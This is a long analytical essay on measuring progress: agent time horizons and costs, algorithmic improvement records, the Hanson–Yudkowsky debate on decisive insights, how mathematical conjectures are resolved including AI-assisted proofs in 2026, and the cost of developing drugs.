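METR's older measure, the *time horizon*, needs much less information about the human curve. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Researchers record how long humans take to succeed at each of many tasks. They then run an agent on every task, usually with a budget large enough that more spending would make little difference, and mark each attempt pass or fail. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent passes half of its attempts.

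Measuring a task's length by how long a human takes to solve it works well when human progress comes in a sudden jump, because the measure uses only the point on the curve where the human succeeds. If a human gets nowhere for 20 hours and then solves the whole problem, the task counts as 20 hours long. Combining many tasks also turns individual successes and failures into a pass rate, which can fall gradually as tasks get longer.

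The drawback of a pass mark is that it doesn't show how far above or below it the agent scored. If a human gained 10% in 40 hours, agents that gain nothing and 9.9% both fail, while agents that gain 10% and 30% both pass. METR's review calls continuous scores much more statistically efficient for this reason.

Comparing agents by pass/fail marks instead of full scores can take more runs, and how many more depends on where the pass mark is. Suppose two agents have scores that follow bell curves with slightly different averages. If the pass mark is near those averages, detecting the difference takes about 1.6 times as many runs as it would with full scores. If the pass mark is two standard deviations higher, it takes nearly eight times as many. If the only possible scores are "solved" and "unsolved", pass/fail marking loses no information.

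Small sets of long tasks make the problem worse. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. If the three tasks were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the model's pass rate would run from 9% to 99%.

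Pass/fail marks also leave out the agent's costs. An agent that solves a two-hour task for $1 gets the same mark as one that spends $1,000, so a long time horizon doesn't show that the agent is better value than a human.

### Can agents do a task cheaply or not at all?

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that cost makes little difference for most tasks, because agents either can do a task more cheaply than humans or can't do it at all. If so, an agent's curve on a pass/fail problem would either have one step at a low budget or stay at zero, and a short test would show which. For example, if an agent solves the problems it can solve for a tenth of the human cost on average, then spending up to 30% of the human cost on each would solve about 95% of them.

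Cunningham also makes two related claims. One is that agents have a lower ceiling than humans. The other, which Cunningham thinks is probably the most useful, is that agents' returns have a lower elasticity than humans' returns at every level of spending. The second claim is easier to test because it doesn't require finding out what an agent could do with an enormous budget.

A low elasticity also affects how much people should spend on agents. Suppose a laboratory spends *E* on agents and gets work worth *V*. It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of value, where the curve's slope is 1. Elasticity is the slope times *E*/*V*, so at that point it equals *E*/*V*. With an elasticity of 0.2, the laboratory spends 20 cents for every dollar of value. Low spending on agents is therefore weak evidence that they aren't useful.

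Cunningham's note leaves its evidence section unfinished, but other data allow a partial test. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord used a METR chart of time horizons against cost to work out what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. On the tasks where they were cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, about a third of the human rate or less.

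Near the limits of their ability, some AI agents were not cheaper than humans. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. The o3 model cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full time horizon, where it failed half the time. Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs might be several times lower.

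The same chart counts against the claim about elasticity at small budgets. Agents' time horizons grew faster than their spending until they reached their cheapest point, while the human curve was close to proportional. Agents had lower elasticity than humans only after that point.

Agents can also solve some tasks only some of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes 19 software tasks that would take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. For the other ten, the cost of a solution depends on the number of attempts and the cost of checking them. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries at $20 each costs $200 per solution, less than the $1,200 that eight hours of human work would cost at METR's wage. If a person had to spend an hour checking each attempt, the cost would rise to $1,700.

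Cunningham's claim therefore seems to roughly describe many tasks, but it fails near the limit of an agent's ability, where the agent can cost more than a human. It also describes the strongest agents poorly on problems with continuous scores. Fable 5 kept improving after the cheap early gains of its 8.7-day run, and a tester who stopped after a day, expecting progress to stall, would have missed half of what it found.

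## Have algorithms improved steadily or in jumps?

Some algorithms have improved steadily and others in jumps, and much of the difference comes from how people score them. Progress tends to look smooth over a few years when the score reflects every small gain in speed or playing strength, but it usually comes in a few large steps when the score changes only after somebody proves a better worst-case guarantee. Language models don't fit this pattern well. Most of the gain in their training efficiency may come from a single design change, but its benefits arrived gradually as the models grew.

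### Chess engines and the speedrun

Stockfish is probably the best example of smooth progress. A third party tests each development build in 20,000 games against a fixed older version, on one machine and with the same time limit, so faster computers can't raise the score. METR reports a gain of about 675 rating points from 2013 to 2026. Stockfish jumped in 2020 when it gained a neural network, but even if that jump added 100 points, it would be only 15% of the total.

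Older chess records show less steady progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. But on one rating list, new versions of a program called Rybka caused large jumps in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader made little visible difference. Another list had a single big jump in 2008, when its organisers seem to have both added a new Rybka and moved to faster computers.

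Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun became smooth only after the first few months. Over the first 19 records, the average step cut training time by about 14%, compared with 1.3% since then. Four steps made up half of the early gain on a log scale: the first improvement on the original program, the Muon optimizer (a 21% cut), a bundle of known techniques (32%) and FlexAttention, a software tool for computing attention efficiently (30%).

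METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the gain on a log scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | 55% | FlexAttention |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | 32% | Connections from early layers to later ones |
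| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 14% | Muon |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, whereas a third of the later records were inventions. The early steps were large mainly because contestants could use years of other people's published research. Once they had caught up with it, they had to find improvements themselves, and these were smaller.

METR also rated each idea's depth, or how non-obvious it was, from "shallow" to "breakthrough". Shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speedup, or nearly 90% of the gain on a log scale. An idea's depth was a poor guide to the size of its speedup. METR rated the FlexAttention record as relatively shallow because the contestants mostly just had to switch to FlexAttention, although it is sophisticated software. Paired Head Attention, a new attention mechanism with no clear precedent, cut the time by only 3.1%. METR called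 Muon a breakthrough because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used it.

How contestants group changes into submissions affects the later steps too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks the 2025 drop in the record time into 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Contestants spread one of these, a change to how much earlier text the model looks at, over four submissions. One of those four also included all or part of two other changes.

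### Records that have slowed down

The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. The *matrix-multiplication exponent*, written ω, is the lowest power of *n* that mathematicians have proved to be enough for very large matrices. It can't fall below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries.

Volker Strassen lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from 3 to 2.8074 in 1969, which is 31% of all the progress so far. By 1990 the record was 2.3755. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it from 2.3737 to 2.371339. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, the improvements after Strassen's, up to 1990, cut the number of operations about 390-fold, while the six recent ones cut it by about 3%.

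The record as a whole is lumpy, but the recent steps are small, with sharply diminishing returns. All of these steps came from human proofs. AI systems have found better ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, but METR's data include no improvement in the matrix multiplication exponent from AI.

The Hutter Prize rewards compression of a fixed one-gigabyte file of Wikipedia text. The size of the program that restores the text counts towards the score, and entrants may use only one processor core and no graphics chips. METR considers the prize's record too sparse to judge. METR's data show no change since October 2023, but they seem to omit awards made in 2024.

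#### Optimisation software

Mixed-integer programming deals with problems such as scheduling, where some quantities must be whole numbers. Grace found that some software for these problems had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Progress was uneven, though, and some versions of a program brought more than five times as much improvement as others, although the versions also came out at irregular intervals.

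Progress has since slowed. Gurobi, a company that makes such software, compares each new release with the previous one on the same machine and problems. Its releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. At that average pace, speed would double about every eight years. The company chooses the test problems, so its customers may see different gains.

A related record, MIPLIB, lists the best known solutions to a public library of problems. Contributors have sent in hundreds of better solutions, but the maintainers publish them in batches, the largest in late 2019 and early 2020. So bursts in this record partly reflect when the maintainers updated the list.

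### What surveys of many algorithms found

Grace's report covers six areas: logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. Grace concluded that progress in these areas tends to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years, and that better algorithms contribute roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

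The best data come from competitions for programs that solve satisfiability problems, where the task is to find values that make a logical formula true. Grace used 190,074 results from 2007, 2009 and 2011. On practical and hand-made problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

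Solving times for individual problems have fallen in much larger jumps than the averages. Among examples collected by the computer scientist João Marques-Silva, one problem took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 1996. Solvers still could not finish another within the time limit in 2008. Marques-Silva chose the examples to show how fast solvers had improved, and a time limit hides any progress made before a program first succeeds. Still, the competition average can fall gradually even if the times for many individual problems drop suddenly.

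Progress can also look smooth because people keep using more computing time. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind each record increased around ten-thousand-fold from 1990. Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms. AI Impacts notes that nobody has updated the findings since 2013, and that progress in machine learning seemed to speed up soon afterwards.

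#### Algorithms with proven guarantees

Sherry and Thompson (2021) found much lumpier progress in a later survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

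By this standard, the families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm. While 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year, about half barely improved. If nearly all the improvements were in the other half, those families had about three each, so the largest step must usually have made up at least a third of the gain.

Finding the best arrangement of a binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items, is an extreme case. With the obvious method, the number of operations grows exponentially with the number of items, *n*. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to *n*³, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to roughly *n* log *n*. Sherry and Thompson found no further improvement among exact methods.

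The size of a step also depends on the amount of data. The median algorithm family improved by an average of 6% a year with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion. For nearest-neighbour search, the total improvement was 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million.

Sherry and Thompson's rule makes a finding of lumpy progress more likely because it leaves out constant-factor speedups, such as halving the running time at every input size. Grace's data include such gains. The rule can also count improvements that have no practical use. The 1990 algorithm behind the matrix multiplication exponent of 2.3755, and its successors, have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. These algorithms seem to be an exception, since including constant factors for the 65% of algorithm families where Sherry and Thompson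 could work them out barely changed the size of the improvements.

The survey can't show whether the algorithm families that didn't improve needed a breakthrough. Some already had the best possible algorithm, and others may have received little research effort.

### Did one design bring most of the gains in language models?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a language model to a given quality took about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012, not counting the effect of better chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which innovations were responsible.

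The researchers began with a small modern model and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, to see how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but when the researchers measured the changes in combination, they found a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying gains from separate experiments can therefore make progress look faster than it was.

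To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer, the design behind most language models today, to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended the curves to the much larger models of 2023.

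| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The switch to transformers makes up 72% of the gain, so this progress is very lumpy. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, but even if the missing factor of 6.5 came entirely from small improvements, the switch would still make up 59%.

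Progress could still look smooth over time, because computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year and the transformer's advantage grew with them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more valuable as models grew. The measured pace therefore also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Models that add mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of the network for each token, appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two.

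The exact shares are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The speedrun could easily miss innovations of this kind, because contestants always train a model of about the same small size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that efficiency at this size improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, and finds no speedrun innovation whose benefit clearly grew with scale. The speedrun's smooth returns are therefore weak evidence about research on the largest models. They may even be misleading about which ideas matter, since a change that saves 2% on a small model could save much more, or nothing, on a large one.

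### Would an acceleration have shown up?

METR checked whether the pace of progress changed from January 2026, when the effects of AI might have become visible, and found no clear acceleration in any of its seven optimisation records. This surprised METR because AI systems had done well on individual problems.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better versions, sped up an important operation in training the Gemini models by 23%. Cunningham adds that it found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in January 2026, continues to train a model while it works on a problem. Its version of a graphics-chip program used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, beat the best human versions by more than 15%. Its developers reported advances on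 all five optimisation problems they attempted.

A large improvement to one component can improve the whole system only slightly, so these results may be too local to affect a broad record of progress. Speeding up the Gemini operation by 23% reduced total training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about 5% of that time.

Most of METR's records also couldn't have shown an acceleration by August. As calculated earlier, reliably detecting a doubling takes about 69 equal successes, and several of these records include at most one a year.

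| Record | Pace before 2026 | Could a doubling since January have shown by August? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | About 50 points a year | Yes |
| NanoGPT speedrun | About 39 records from January 2025 to January 2026 | Yes, but the earlier pace was uneven |
| MIPLIB | Batches of very different sizes | Doubtful |
| CIFAR-10 image-training speedrun | Occasional records, some very large | Probably not |
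| Gurobi | One release a year | No |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | About one improvement every two years | No |
| Hutter Prize | Very few improvements | No |

We would expect an average of only about 0.25 improvements to the matrix exponent in seven months. If improvements arrive at random, there would have been an 8% chance of seeing none in that time even if they had been arriving ten times as often.

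Stockfish is much more informative. At its usual pace it would gain about 30 points in seven months, and 20,000 games are enough to measure its strength to within a few points, so a doubling of that pace should have been visible. But developers credited a language model for only one change to the main program, which made it 0.6% faster. The lack of acceleration may simply mean that Stockfish's developers hadn't made much use of AI.

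METR's method can detect a large enough change even when the starting number is small. Reported security flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June, about an eightfold increase in the monthly rate.

#### Counting records or measuring time

Progress in the speedrun looks different depending on the measure. Contestants set about 39 records between January 2025 and January 2026 and about 24 more by April, so the number of records per month more than doubled. METR doesn't treat this as clear evidence of an AI effect, because the pace had already picked up in September 2025, before its January cut-off. Some contestants may also have used AI without saying so.

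The time itself, however, fell by an average of 5% to 6% a month from January 2025 to March 2026, and then by 3% to 4% a month from March to June, when it went from 85.56 seconds to 77.34. According to a post collected by Backlist (2026), the latest improvement came from a group called Recursive, which used an AI system to cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. That is a 3% improvement, a little more than twice the average step.

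AI systems had already made improvements of ordinary size. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly rewrite the August 2025 record program. The best of about 900 versions took 172.68 seconds instead of 175.2, a gain of 1.4%. The main change was to store some weights of the model being trained at lower precision. Some of the gain may have been luck, since this was the fastest of so many versions.

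In METR's classification, the first four records that credit an AI agent all used imported or adapted ideas. This is weak evidence of a limitation of AI, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. One of the agents also found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human had noticed.

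In the CIFAR-10 contest, entrants try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip in the shortest time. The company Hiverge used its AI system to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which METR notes isn't outstanding by the contest's historical standards. Because the record has fallen in steps this large before, a single AI success is weak evidence about the overall pace.

METR's data also cover only public discoveries. AI companies might be finding improvements faster without publishing them, and some limit how much their public models can help with research on frontier AI.

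### Hanson and Yudkowsky on big ideas

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have argued since 2008 about whether AI will advance through many small innovations or a few decisive insights. Hanson expects mostly small innovations and doubts that one team will leap ahead. Yudkowsky thinks that a few insights into how to build a mind could matter much more than years of incremental work, and that an AI system able to improve itself could then advance very quickly. MIRI published a long version of Yudkowsky's argument in 2013 as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

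Yudkowsky's best-known evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar structure, yet humans can do far more. Hanson replies that much of the difference comes from culture, which lets people collect and share many small discoveries.

They had a similar disagreement in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed versions trained on human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a sign that a simple, powerful design could quickly overtake a large body of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a big advance on one task doesn't show that one team could pull ahead on most tasks.

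The records of practical algorithms mostly support Hanson. Stockfish and the later speedrun have advanced through many small changes, and Grace found fairly smooth progress in several other areas. Yudkowsky's side could answer that these are mature problems with fixed rules, where researchers improve an existing design instead of looking for a new one.

A famous jump in computer vision shows how hard it can be to say what counts as one insight. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team reached an error rate of about 15% in a contest to recognise objects in pictures, while other teams were at about 25%. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed this apparent breakthrough to an established type of network, very efficient code for graphics chips, a large dataset, and eight months spent trying "various tricks to improve the results".

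The transformer is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, it contributed more to training efficiency at large scale than all the other innovations they studied combined. This counts against Hanson's claim that most of the value comes from small innovations.

The transformer is weaker evidence that one team can leap ahead. Google's researchers published it in 2017, other companies adopted it, and its advantage grew over several years as they trained larger models. But a company that found a similarly valuable design today might keep it secret, and the company with the most computing power would gain the most from it. Rivals might also overlook the idea in small experiments, because its benefit could look modest until someone tried it in a large training run.

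## How do discoveries in mathematics and the natural sciences arrive?

Famous problems in mathematics usually stay open for decades and are then solved in one step, so a funder who follows one of them for five years will most likely see no progress. A single drug project is also a gamble, but the drug industry runs so many that new medicines arrive at a fairly steady rate. Physical technologies mostly improve gradually, with occasional jumps equal to a century of earlier progress. In 2026, AI systems raised the pace in mathematics so much that the change is visible even in very short lists of problems.

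### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and settled, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years.

The average wait for solved conjectures alone would be too short, because it would leave out the ones that are still open. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts an open conjecture for as many years as it has existed. If mathematicians solve one of ten conjectures after 20 years, 90% are still open at that age. If three of the others are only 30 years old, they drop out of the calculation at that point. When mathematicians solve one of the remaining six after 40 years,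 the estimated share still open falls to 90% × 5/6, or 75%.

A half-life of 117 years means that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year, and that the average wait is 169 years. Over five years the chance is 3%. By the 3/*x* rule for projects without a success, a funder who backs one conjecture for five years without a solution can conclude only that the average wait is probably longer than 20 months.

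The exponential fit is a little surprising because it implies that an old conjecture is as likely to be resolved in a given year as a new one. We would expect the old ones to be harder, since the easy ones should have been resolved first. Perhaps they are harder, but the number of mathematicians has grown enough to compensate. The study counts years rather than hours of work, so it can't test this explanation.

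Bergal also lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make it too long. Few conjectures in the data are old enough to show what happens at the longest waits.

### Short lists of famous problems

METR counted solutions on several well-known lists in August 2026. The table compares its counts up to the end of 2025 with the counts expected from a 117-year half-life.

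| List | Problems | Solved by end of 2025 | Predicted | METR's verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (1900) | 28, counting sub-questions | 12 | 15 | Too sparse |
| Smale (1998) | 18 | 4 | 3 | One AI-assisted solution in 2026 |
| Millennium Prize (2000) | 7 | 1 | 1 | Too sparse |
| Green (2018) | 101, counting sub-questions | 13 | 4 | Possible acceleration |

The half-life predicts the first three lists well, but this is only a weak check because many of these problems are probably in the Wikipedia data too. Another nine of Hilbert's problems are too vague or disputed for METR to date a solution. Ben Green's problems have been solved about three times as fast as predicted, perhaps because Green wrote a working list for researchers in a few fields rather than a set of challenges for the century.

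METR also looked at the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry. Researchers had solved 13 of them by 2010 and have solved only four since, in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. A funder watching from 2010 to 2014 would have seen solutions stop in a productive field. But METR doesn't know when each problem joined the list, so it can't say how much the rate of solutions really fell.

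When METR published its counts, AI had helped solve three problems on these lists in 2026. The best known was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. It had been open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026), until the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in July. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

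The evidence soon became much stronger. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof showed that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the same result without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

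Also in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library verified the proof.

These results bring the Millennium list to at least three solutions out of seven and Smale's list to at least seven out of 18. Three of Smale's problems were solved in 2026, compared with four in the previous 27 years. At the old pace, the chance of three or more in one year would have been about one in 2,000. So a list too short to show a doubling of the pace could still show a change this large, but not how large it was. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of the lists, so adding the lists together would count it three times. Alpöge had a part in all three of the 2026 solutions on Smale's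 list, so they are closer to one burst than to three independent events.

Forecasters expected the Riemann proof to come much later than it did. In July, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still around 2035. Mowshowitz also describes a forecast by Claude, which put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. A half-life of 117 years gives almost the same figure, 0.06%. Claude's estimate would have been sensible in most of the previous 167 years, but it relied on the rate of discovery staying the same.

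#### A longer list with unreliable dates

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left far more problems than these lists contain, and Thomas Bloom's website now catalogues more than 1,200. METR sees a clear acceleration in the solving of these problems, but has trouble measuring it. Bloom's site records when an entry changed from "open" to "solved", which can be long after somebody found the solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports 111 such changes between January 2024 and August 2025, including some for problems that had been solved years earlier.

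METR tried to avoid this by using the publication year of the paper that Bloom cites for each solution. This series rises in 2024 and again in 2026. The second rise, when AI systems produced many solutions, has drawn most of the attention, but METR has no good explanation for the first. The problems also vary greatly in importance, from obscure puzzles to the unit distance conjecture. A mathematics funder who relied on this list from 2021 to 2025 might have seen an improvement that came partly from better record-keeping.

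### The hundred most-discussed problems

A good list of problems for measuring the pace of discovery is long enough that some are solved every year, and its problems are chosen without regard to which ones AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

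The earlier total was at most 31 in 34 years, so the pace rose at least 70-fold. If it had risen only tenfold from the rate implied by the 117-year half-life, a list of seven problems would still have had an 81% chance of yielding no solutions in six months, compared with 5% for a list of 100. If the 32 solutions were independent of each other, chance alone would cause an error of about 18% in the new rate.

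A funder who watched the same 100 problems from 2021 to 2025 would have expected at most about one solution a year, and concluded that the next 32 would take more than three decades.

Counting mentions favors old problems, which have had longer to become well known, and conjectures that other theorems depend on, which appear in many papers whether or not anybody is working on them. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has AI models from four families compare pairs of problems by importance, and combines the comparisons into one ranking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single release by OpenAI on October 6 included proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. AI models might rate problems differently from mathematicians, but they would have to be very bad judges for few of the 90 results to matter.

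AI results also do not seem to come disproportionately from problems that a single lucky example could settle. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a share of 21% in OpenAI's release.

Progress over the next six months is much harder to estimate than progress over the last six. Ninety results from one model in one release are strong evidence about that model but weaker evidence of how often such models will appear. If most of the 32 solutions came from two or three new models, the error in an estimate of the long-run rate is closer to 60% or 70% than to 18%. Also, at most 68 of the 100 problems on the list are left, and at the recent pace they would run out in a little over a year.

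Tao (2026) thinks that good problems could become scarce in mathematics generally. Anyone can invent unlimited questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but few of them teach mathematicians anything. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. If Tao is right, a falling count in 2027 might mean that mathematicians had run out of good problems, even though AI systems were still getting better at solving them.

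#### What did the solutions cost?

Hardly anybody knows what mathematicians have spent on the famous problems, but the October release gives a rough cost for AI. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, about 234 of which (63%) were full solutions. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. That is about 17 times the cost of the successful attempts alone. The real figure could be higher, because the model may have run longer on problems it couldn't solve, and people had to choose the problems and check the answers.

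The return on a single attempt was still extremely lumpy, since a funder who paid for one would have had a 94% chance of getting no full solution. A funder who paid for all 4,000 would know the success rate for that model on that set of problems to within about 6%. If the same model were run again on the 3,766 unsolved problems, it would probably solve a smaller share of them, as in the apple-picking model.

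### Gaps between primes

Some problems in mathematics have a score that can improve in many steps. METR collected data on several, including bounds for packing spheres, but didn't think it understood them well enough to draw conclusions. The history of research on gaps between prime numbers shows why such data can be hard to interpret.

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A weaker version is that, for some fixed number *B*, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most *B*. Nobody had proved this for any *B* until the spring of 2013, when Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved it for *B* = 70 million.

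Zhang hadn't tried to get the smallest possible number, and other mathematicians quickly began to lower it. Tao organised an open online collaboration, Polymath8, whose members worked on separate parts of the argument and posted improvements as they found them.

| Date | Bound *B* | Who | Share of the reduction since Zhang, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang | |
| July 2013 | 4,680 | Polymath8 | 77% |
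| November 2013 | 600 | James Maynard | 16% |
| April 2014 | 246 | Polymath8, with Maynard | 7% |

The first row of improvements, from 70 million to 4,680, combines dozens of smaller ones made over about eleven weeks. Zhang's breakthrough made this smooth progress possible. Maynard's result doesn't quite fit that pattern, because its method didn't need Zhang's main advance. Tao found much the same method independently. Maynard's result was therefore a second breakthrough, though it looks like a modest step in the table beside the first row.

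Zhang's share of the progress depends entirely on how we score it. If the score records only whether a finite bound has been proved, Zhang made all of the progress. If the score is 1/*B*, which starts at zero and rises as the bound *B* gets tighter, Zhang's proof accounts for 0.0004% of the gain up to 246, and the final improvement, from 600 to 246, accounts for 59%. On a log scale, Zhang's step is infinitely large. I doubt that any mathematician would accept 0.0004%, but we can't rule it out from the numbers alone.

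A funder watching from 2008 to 2012 would have seen no change in the score. An expert might have been more hopeful, since Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown in 2005 that a bound of 16 would follow from an unproved assumption about how primes are spread out. Between 2013 and 2017 the bound fell by a factor of about 285,000, and the whole drop came in the first year. It then stayed at 246 for more than a decade. Polymath8 had shown that these methods reach only 6 even with a stronger unproved assumption, so getting to 2 would take another new idea.

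### New drugs

Drug development is all-or-nothing, like proving a conjecture, because regulators either approve a drug or they don't. But companies record what they spend on failures, and thousands of projects run at once.

In *Lessons from 60 years of pharmaceutical innovation* (2009), Bernard Munos of the drug company Eli Lilly examined the 1,222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1950 and 2008. He found that a company's approvals arrived much like random events at a constant rate. Its cumulative total rose in a nearly straight line for decades, despite large increases in spending and many changes of management.

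Even the most productive companies averaged only about one new drug a year. At that rate, a company would expect five approvals in five years, with an error of 45%. It would have a one in eight chance of getting two or fewer. A company that averages one drug every two years has an 8% chance of getting none in five years. A board that replaced its head of research after five bad years would therefore often be replacing someone because of bad luck.

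Approval counts for the drug industry as a whole are much easier to interpret. The FDA's drug centre approved 220 new drugs from 2015 to 2019 and 245 from 2020 to 2024, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yearly counts varied more than they would if approvals arrived at random, but nearly all of the excess variation came from 2016, when approvals fell to 22. The FDA had approved some drugs ahead of schedule in late 2015, so they didn't count towards the 2016 total.

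#### The cost of an approved drug

Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen calculated the cost of developing a new drug, including the cost of failures, in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016). They used confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

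| Stage | Average cost of the stage | Share of drugs that reach it | Expected cost per drug entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $25 million | 100% | $25 million |
| Phase II | $59 million | 60% | $35 million |
| Phase III | $255 million | 21% | $54 million |
| Total | | | $114 million |

Trials cost an average of $114 million for each drug that enters them, but only 11.8% of those drugs win approval, so trials cost about $965 million per approved drug. The trials of a successful drug cost about $339 million on average, so roughly two-thirds of trial spending goes to drugs that fail. Laboratory and animal research adds $430 million per approved drug, for a total of about $1.4 billion.

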